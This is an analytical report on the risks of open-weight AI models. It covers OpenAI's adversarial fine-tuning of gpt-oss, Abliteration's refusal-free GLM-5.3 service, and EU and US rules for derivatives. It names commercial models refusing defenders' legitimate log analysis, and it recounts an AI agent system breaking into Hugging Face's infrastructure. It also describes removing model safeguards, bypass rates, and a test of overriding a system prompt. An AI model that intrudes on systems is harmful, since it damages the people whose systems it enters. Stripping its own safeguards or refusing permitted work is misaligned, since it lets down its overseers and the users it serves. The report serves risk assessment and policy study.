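The expert scores in the table come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common answer) | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 |
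| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both expert scores and o3 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

OpenAI needed the exercise because testing only the released model would have missed what a fine-tuned version could do. On the long-form questions, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused, while the biology version outscored the human experts.

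SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it was generally the strongest open model, often by a small margin. Its lead was clear only on TroubleshootingBench, where even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other open models by more than chance would explain.

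Training for cybersecurity achieved little, and the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and that it stayed below High in both domains. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others or give them the same tools.

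### From a few derivatives to all of them

OpenAI made only a handful of derivatives, but the argument for release has to cover everyone else's. Let C(w) be the dangerous capability of a model with weights w, let w* be the most dangerous derivative the developer can make, and let T be the danger line. The argument then runs:

1. The developer's worst derivative is below the line: C(w*) < T.
2. No outsider can make a more capable one: C(w) ≤ C(w*) for every outsider's derivative w.
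3. Therefore C(w) < T for all of them.
4. If the tested domains include every way a model could enable severe harm, no derivative will enable it.

If the premises hold, this is stronger evidence than a test of the base release, because it applies to derivatives that don't exist yet, whatever their makers intend. Wallace and colleagues note that harmless training in general science or cybersecurity can produce dangerous skills as a by-product.

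Outsiders cannot fully check even the first step. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below the High threshold.

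METR also points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that these models were not yet dangerous in biology therefore depended heavily on one skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench partly to check that skill, using protocols that were not online.

### Was OpenAI's effort an upper bound?

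Few outsiders could match OpenAI's training system. The team also took criticism from outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR, which made 17 of the 22, judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. However, METR's brief excluded anything that would take more than 14 business days.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways their work may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not continue pretraining the model on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They suspect this last step would not quickly improve the model, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on twice as much biology data. But this evidence is indirect, and they acknowledge that adding the missing texts might help.

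The model card describes the capture-the-flag results as likely lower bounds, since a better harness could raise them substantially. C(w*) may therefore be well above its measured value, so the measurement does not show that every outsider's derivative will stay below that value. Reviewers had recommended sampling several answers and keeping the best one throughout the tests, but OpenAI followed this recommendation only partly, because it expected little gain.

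OpenAI allowed its hypothetical attacker a budget in the "seven figures", which could also cover the computing time used to train gpt-oss-120b itself. That training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Money alone therefore does not distinguish this attacker from a company that could train such a model from scratch. The company would also need data, expertise and money for failed experiments, but some companies have all of these.

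METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on. Derivatives commonly develop this way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users need no skill to benefit. The upper bound must therefore hold for the most capable outsider who shares a derivative. OpenAI's effort was probably greater than that of a hobbyist or small team in 2025, but the study gives much less assurance about a well-funded laboratory.

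### Biology, cybersecurity and other harms

OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to test two of the three risk areas in its framework. It did not fine-tune for the third, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the High level and more training seemed unlikely to change that, though it did test the released and non-refusing versions there. The exercise did not cover manipulation or loss of control, which DeepSeek's policy includes.

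For some harms, testing a model's maximum ability adds almost no useful information. Wallace and colleagues mention reports of people using existing models to write phishing messages. Even a modest model can do that, so no realistic capability limit would prevent it. The main obstacles are refusals, which a derivative may have lost, and safeguards outside the model.

Even within biology, most of the tests use harmless questions in place of dangerous work. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could complete a real project with the model's help. The model might also help in ways that written questions don't measure, even if it scores low on them. The released gpt-oss accepts only text, which limits its use for laboratory problems that depend on images. Someone might later try to add image input, which OpenAI's fine-tuning did not cover.

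### Better tools and more attempts

The argument also depends on later tools and data adding little, which OpenAI's own biology results give some reason to doubt. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool. If a browser helped that much in 2025, a better research tool might help more, even with the same weights. Casper and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a model that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

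Browsing hardly helped in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did not browse in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures were general mistakes in agent work, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues think this explains why the specialised training did so little, since gpt-oss had already had extensive agent training.

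But makers of tool-calling fine-tunes and harnesses try to fix these same weaknesses. The Terminal-Bench comparison showed that a better harness alone can raise a model's score considerably. An agent derivative built for ordinary office work might therefore be better at cyberattacks than the version OpenAI trained for them. Testing gpt-oss derivatives in current harnesses on the same challenges would show whether this has happened.

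Outsiders can also try more often. OpenAI fitted the share of professional challenges solved at least once in k attempts with

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how far repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and a smaller α means that retries help less. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches public code in private, but a deterrent for anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

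Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, tools or agent abilities. After an open release, however, people outside the developer make most of these changes. The developer can repeat the test with a new harness and warn people about the result, but it cannot recall the weights.

### What has happened since the comparison with o3

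OpenAI's o3 was already an imperfect measure of the frontier in August 2025, because OpenAI had begun to treat its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. AI capabilities in cybersecurity have changed even more. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working exploits without human guidance.

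Open models have also advanced. Forkast reports that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 27 July 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail proprietary ones by only several months.

Someone looking for the most dangerous starting point today would therefore probably choose a different model, and the 2025 results don't measure how dangerous a derivative of Kimi K3 could be. The gpt-oss weights themselves haven't become more capable, though newer tools might make them so. A new release that scored below o3 would be well behind the current frontier, so o3 is no longer a useful standard for deciding which models need this kind of scrutiny.

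Comparing each release with existing open models has a different weakness, which is that small gains can add up. Suppose developers regard a gain of 3 points over the best open model as too small to matter. Ten releases in a row could then raise the best score by 30 points without any of them counting as a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They add that if progress continues, even small open models may eventually reach High.

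### More hidden ability in larger models

For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, measured how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards conceal. They define the safety gap as

safety gap = capability with safeguards removed − capability with safeguards intact

The team tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. Dangerous capabilities rose substantially once the safeguards were removed, and the gap grew with model size.

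This does not necessarily mean that larger models have weaker safeguards. If a small model and a large one both refuse every dangerous question, both score about zero. The large model usually knows more, so removing its refusals reveals more. A developer therefore can't use a worst-case result for a small model to show that a larger one in the same family is safe. OpenAI's choice to fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model was sensible for the same reason.

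Removing safeguards shows what a model can already do, but OpenAI also trained its biology and cyber versions of gpt-oss to improve their skills. The FAR.AI measurements are therefore a useful minimum for a worst-case estimate, because a determined developer might produce a more capable model.

### Which developers have repeated the test

Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on frontier open-weight models contain no tests of modified versions. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

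Thinking Machines has since done a version of the test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The variants offered no help beyond what existing open models provide. But the company's account gives no scores and describes only training for compliance, without the extra training in biology and cybersecurity that OpenAI used. It therefore supports the narrower claim that removing refusals from these models does not reveal unusually dangerous skills.

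The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. Z.AI first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. The framework's account of that release does not mention adversarial fine-tuning among those evaluations.

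DeepSeek's outside assessment and its December policy both cover testing a model without the hosted service's guardrails, which is different from training the model to be more dangerous.

A developer that published no report may still have run the test. CTC Sentinel (2026) notes that developers measure safety in private, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. Developers also lack an agreed method for the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* holds that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but that researchers still don't know how to estimate it rigorously. Two developers' results may therefore differ because one put more effort into the fine-tuning.

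### Accidents need a different test

Even if every premise holds and no derivative of gpt-oss can help a novice make a biological weapon, a derivative could still delete the thesis folder in the disk-cleaning example. That takes one short command, which almost any tool-calling model can write. The owner would lose the files because the agent acted without checking, and a weak model may do that more often than a strong one.

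OpenAI's study estimates an upper bound on C(w), but an accident rate depends on the setting and the users as well as the weights. The malicious versions are also poor stand-ins for careless agents, because OpenAI trained them to answer biology questions and solve hacking challenges, and their scores don't measure whether they would ask before deleting a file.

In one test of the released models, OpenAI used a user message to try to make the model say a phrase that its system prompt forbade. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, but the gpt-oss figures apply only to the weights as released.

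Searching for the worst derivative would not help a deployer estimate the risk of accidents. Anyone can train an agent to delete files without asking, so the worst possible accident rate is close to 100% for any open-weight model, whatever the rate among the derivatives people actually use. The search is more useful for expert biological skill, which is hard enough to add that a strong effort's failure is informative.

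A developer would learn more by testing typical derivatives. Tse and colleagues recommend considering a range of possible variants instead of a single deployed system, and they list the accidental loss of safeguards during harmless fine-tuning as a separate risk. Before release, OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss on several popular tool-calling datasets, run each version in the same harness, and counted how often it paid, deleted or sent something without the required confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych's shopping tasks are already a test of this kind. This would give a range of accident rates for ordinary derivatives, though unusual ones could fall outside it.

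## Who answers for a derivative: sellers, hosts and the law

OpenAI kept its malicious versions of gpt-oss private, but since around the start of September 2026 Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, has offered a paid, refusal-free derivative of GLM-5.3, a much newer open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai had not yet published the weights on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the derivative appeared within three weeks of their release.

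A customer who uses such a model to break into a hospital's network has committed a crime. It is less clear what Z.ai or Abliteration should have done beforehand. Current rules in the EU and the US place few duties on people who change a model and pass it on.

### A refusal-free GLM-5.3 for sale

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and it was much better than GLM-5.2 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September.

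Abliteration advertises its version for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* suggests the target market is developers annoyed by excessive refusals, especially from Anthropic's Fable 5. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also mentions trust and safety teams, synthetic data, machine-learning research and defence contractors, and its search keywords include "claude refused prompt alternative".

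The company kept a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm and can't produce images or video. In May, its terms, on a page called *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, allowed only authorised security testing and research. Customers needed explicit written permission for any system they targeted, and the company could investigate abuse and suspend accounts. Business customers can also add their own rules and audit logs.

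These terms may be hard to enforce. The company's home page advertises "zero retention by default", so it might have little to examine if a victim complained a week after an attack, though it could still screen requests as they arrive. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company doesn't check who its customers are. If so, the company relies on customers' word that they have the written permission its terms require.

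Abliteration also claims that GLM-5.3's reasoning, coding and agent abilities carry over unchanged. In experiments, some other abliterated models became more optimistic or worse at using tools, so customers have reason to test that claim before relying on it.

Critics object to the business as a whole. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called it a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in similar services. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. In October, Abliteration launched a cheaper version the same week researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, called the timing the worst possible for anyone who isn't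 a hacker.

How much danger the derivative adds depends on how well the original model's safeguards worked. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and the comparison favours Anthropic's products. But if the figures are roughly right, a determined attacker could already get much of what Abliteration sells by using the original model.

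Abliteration's service mainly makes this easier, because customers need neither the hardware to run GLM-5.3 nor any skill at getting round refusals. Even at four bits per weight, the model's weights take up about 377 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

### When defenders meet refusals

Abliteration's co-founder, identified only as Devon, argues that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. An incident at Hugging Face that July gives this argument some support.

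Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure through a malicious dataset and stolen credentials. To reconstruct what happened, the security team wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

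Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the commercial models that had "refused a large part of that work" as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released. So neither side used a derivative with its refusals removed. The GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face names is Z.ai's own release, and it complied with enough requests for the job.

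The incident is therefore better evidence for open weights than for abliteration. It also involved a request to read an attacker's log, whereas Devon's argument is about asking for a working attack, a more serious request that GLM-5.2 might have refused.

Hugging Face says that running the model on its own systems also kept attack data and stolen credentials from leaving them. A customer who sends the same log to Abliteration's API gives up that benefit, whatever the service promises about retaining data.

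The company advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, takes a similar view in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, saying the problem is that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way past the guardrails. Offering one would probably reduce legitimate demand for refusal-free models, though people who want to keep their data in-house would still need open weights.

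### What a developer gives up

Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people modify GLM-5.3, according to Axios. It presented the model as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. According to a public radio report carried by WYSU (2026), the companies behind open-weight models have no idea how people are using them.

A developer's powers to monitor, filter and withdraw a model end at its own service, but whoever runs a copy elsewhere may gain them.

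| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can withdraw it | Who can enforce outer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on the developer's service | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Derivative, sold through an API | Seller | Seller, for its own service only | Seller |
| Derivative, on a user's computer | User | User, for that copy only | User |

Abliteration therefore has most of the powers over its customers that Z.ai gave up. These powers make a paid service easier to regulate than a file anyone can download, because an authority can order an identifiable company to keep records or block certain requests. But closing the service would not remove GLM-5.3 from circulation, and another company could repeat the edit.

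A developer can also try to restrict use through legal terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Apache 2.0 grants everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the material without requiring them to accept any terms first, so a separate ban on particular uses has no legal basis.

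Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't refer to it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no clear notice of, so Alibaba might struggle to enforce the policy there. Custom licences such as Meta's for Llama are easier to enforce because they include the restrictions. Such terms can also apply to a model's derivatives. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models that DeepSeek started from.

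Even a well-written licence may be hard to enforce. These licences depend on copyright, which requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether it covers model weights. A developer that can't see how people use its model will also seldom learn that someone has broken the terms.

### What the hosting platform can do

Hugging Face can remove a derivative even when the original model's developer has no power over it. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the platform restricts malicious code and content designed to give unauthorised access to computers, and can act immediately on clear violations. It can also suspend or close accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

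According to ConductAtlas's summary, the policy also requires uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk before they share anything that could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror content. Removing a model's refusals may make both kinds of misuse easier. A maker who removed refusals about hacking but kept those two protections would have a better case under this rule.

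It is harder to say how the rule on unauthorised access applies. A program that steals passwords is designed for that purpose. An abliterated general model can help write one, but its maker can cite legitimate uses such as fiction, court translation and security research. If Hugging Face judged models by what they make possible, it might also have to remove many unmodified ones, since Fasano and colleagues easily got harmful help from the original GLM-5.3.

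Removing a model also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face can't remove Abliteration's derivative, because Abliteration doesn't offer its modified weights for download.

### Safety statements and the weights they describe

Platforms could instead require more informative model cards. In the survey of 500 models, 75.2% of the cards had some safety-specific fields, but many contained only general warnings, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content. A model's popularity had no meaningful relation to how much its card covered (R² below 0.01). Coverage depended more on the developer, and cards from Meta and Google were fuller than those from Qwen.

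*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a standard safety card for each model. The card would list the model's heritage, meaning the earlier models and model-written data that shaped it, and the source of its safety training. It would also document actual safety tests, including the conditions under which safeguards fail.

Two Llamas in the NICT audit probably never had Meta's refusal training. A deployer could have seen from a heritage field that Meta's refusal tests never applied to these models.

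A model card would be clearer still if each safety result were listed with the exact weights tested and no longer counted once someone changed them. The maker of a derivative could then not copy the base release's refusal rate onto a new card. But applying this rule to every result would discard useful evidence, because a dangerous ability in the base release will probably survive a light fine-tune. It would make more sense to keep the warnings and void only the reassuring results.

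A new model card could still be inaccurate, because an individual who publishes a fine-tune for free may have no money to test it.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that people build from them. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

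Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become a provider, but rarely does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third as much computing as training the original did. Regulators measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

A modifier often can't know how much computing went into the original model. For those cases, the guidelines set substitute thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

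OculusMind-ToolCall-8B shows how far below the line an ordinary fine-tune falls. A common estimate for the computing used in training is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The formula somewhat overstates the cost of LoRA, which doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. OculusMindAI trained once on 14,456 examples. Suppose that these averaged 1,000 tokens each. The model has about 8.9 billion parameters, so

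C = 6 × (8.9 × 10⁹) × (1.45 × 10⁷) ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁷

If Ministral doesn't count as a systemic-risk model and OculusMindAI can't estimate how much compute Mistral used to train it, the threshold is about 43,000 times the compute OculusMindAI used for its fine-tune. OculusMindAI would have had to train on more than 600 billion tokens to reach it.

Larger derivatives are also below the threshold. The table includes a hypothetical LoRA run on GLM-5.3 with 100 million tokens, and the largest Hermes 4 model. The Hermes 4 figure is based on the assumptions that Nous Research used each of its 19 billion training tokens once and that training Meta's original model took at least 10²⁵ operations. The GLM-5.3 figure is too high because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

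| Derivative | Computing (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Threshold ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OculusMind-ToolCall-8B | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 × 10²² | 43,000 |
| LoRA on GLM-5.3, if it is not a systemic-risk model | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²² | 74 |
| LoRA on GLM-5.3, if it is a systemic-risk model | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7,400 |
| Largest Hermes 4 | 4.6 × 10²² | At least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | At least 72 |

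The rule measures how much computing a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. OculusMind's tiny run doubled the number of wrong calls on one set of test items. Abliteration takes almost no computing, even less than the LoRA runs, and can remove most of a model's refusals.

The Commission set a high threshold because it wants most developers to build on existing models without regulatory burdens. A lower one would turn thousands of hobbyists into providers. Slaughter and May expect few modifiers to meet the criterion for now.

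The threshold is only part of the test, though. Slaughter and May describe it as an indication of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A regulator could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a highly capable model increases its systemic risk, however little compute the change required. But the FAQ ties provider status so closely to the one-third figure that a modifier below it could reasonably expect not to be treated as a provider.

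Crossing the threshold would also give deployers less information than they need. The Commission limits the documentation duty to the changes and the new training data. A list of OculusMind's datasets would have helped an expert guess that the model might call tools too readily, but confirming this would have required a test.

### Duties that remain with the original developer

The developer of an open model may also have few documentation duties. If it releases the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the AI Act exempts it from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Because the one-third rule also exempts a modifier whose change was small, the deployer of a derivative can be left with no legal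 right to safety information from anyone.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, even when the weights are public.

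These duties are awkward to apply to open weights. A provider can track incidents on its own service, but it will learn of one involving someone else's fine-tune only if somebody reports it. Protecting weights against theft also does little once they are published. The duty to assess risks is more promising because it covers risks from a model's release and use. A provider of open weights could hardly ignore that people are likely to modify them, and adversarial fine-tuning before release would be one way to assess that risk.

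The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to check that their paperwork, including the information for downstream companies, is complete and consistent.

### Rules for the finished system

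A company that turns a derivative into a product has duties regardless of how little training it did. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that providers must design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. New guidelines extend this duty to agents, which must also disclose whom they are acting for. A company selling an agent that books appointments by email must build in these disclosures whether the agent uses Mistral's original model or somebody's fine-tune.

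Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, apply from December 2027. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending them. This could apply to someone who advertises an unrestricted agent for every purpose and assumes the customer takes on all the responsibility.

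The EU recently banned systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban also covers anyone who puts a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output, so someone who sold an image generator after removing those protections could break the law without intending such output. The ban covers images, video and audio, so Abliteration's text-only model appears to fall outside it.

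### The United States

US federal rules are much more limited. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for the largest American developers to submit new models for a government safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that the framework exempts all open-source models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

On 29 September, President Trump and technology executives signed a document at the White House agreeing that AI companies should police themselves. Trump reportedly called it "morally binding" (Wright, 2026, *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*). Even if kept, a promise by large developers does little to constrain a small company that modifies someone else's weights.

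California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act imposes legal duties, including disclosure of safety risks, mainly on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 2,000 times the computing estimated above for the largest Hermes 4 fine-tune. Like the EU's one-third rule, the act focuses on the companies that train the biggest models.

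A US seller can therefore offer a refusal-free agent model without having to show any federal authority how the model behaves. Abliteration chose its own limits on abuse material and self-harm, and it could drop its requirement that customers have permission to attack their targets without breaking any federal AI rule. Its customers would still be subject to the laws against breaking into computers.
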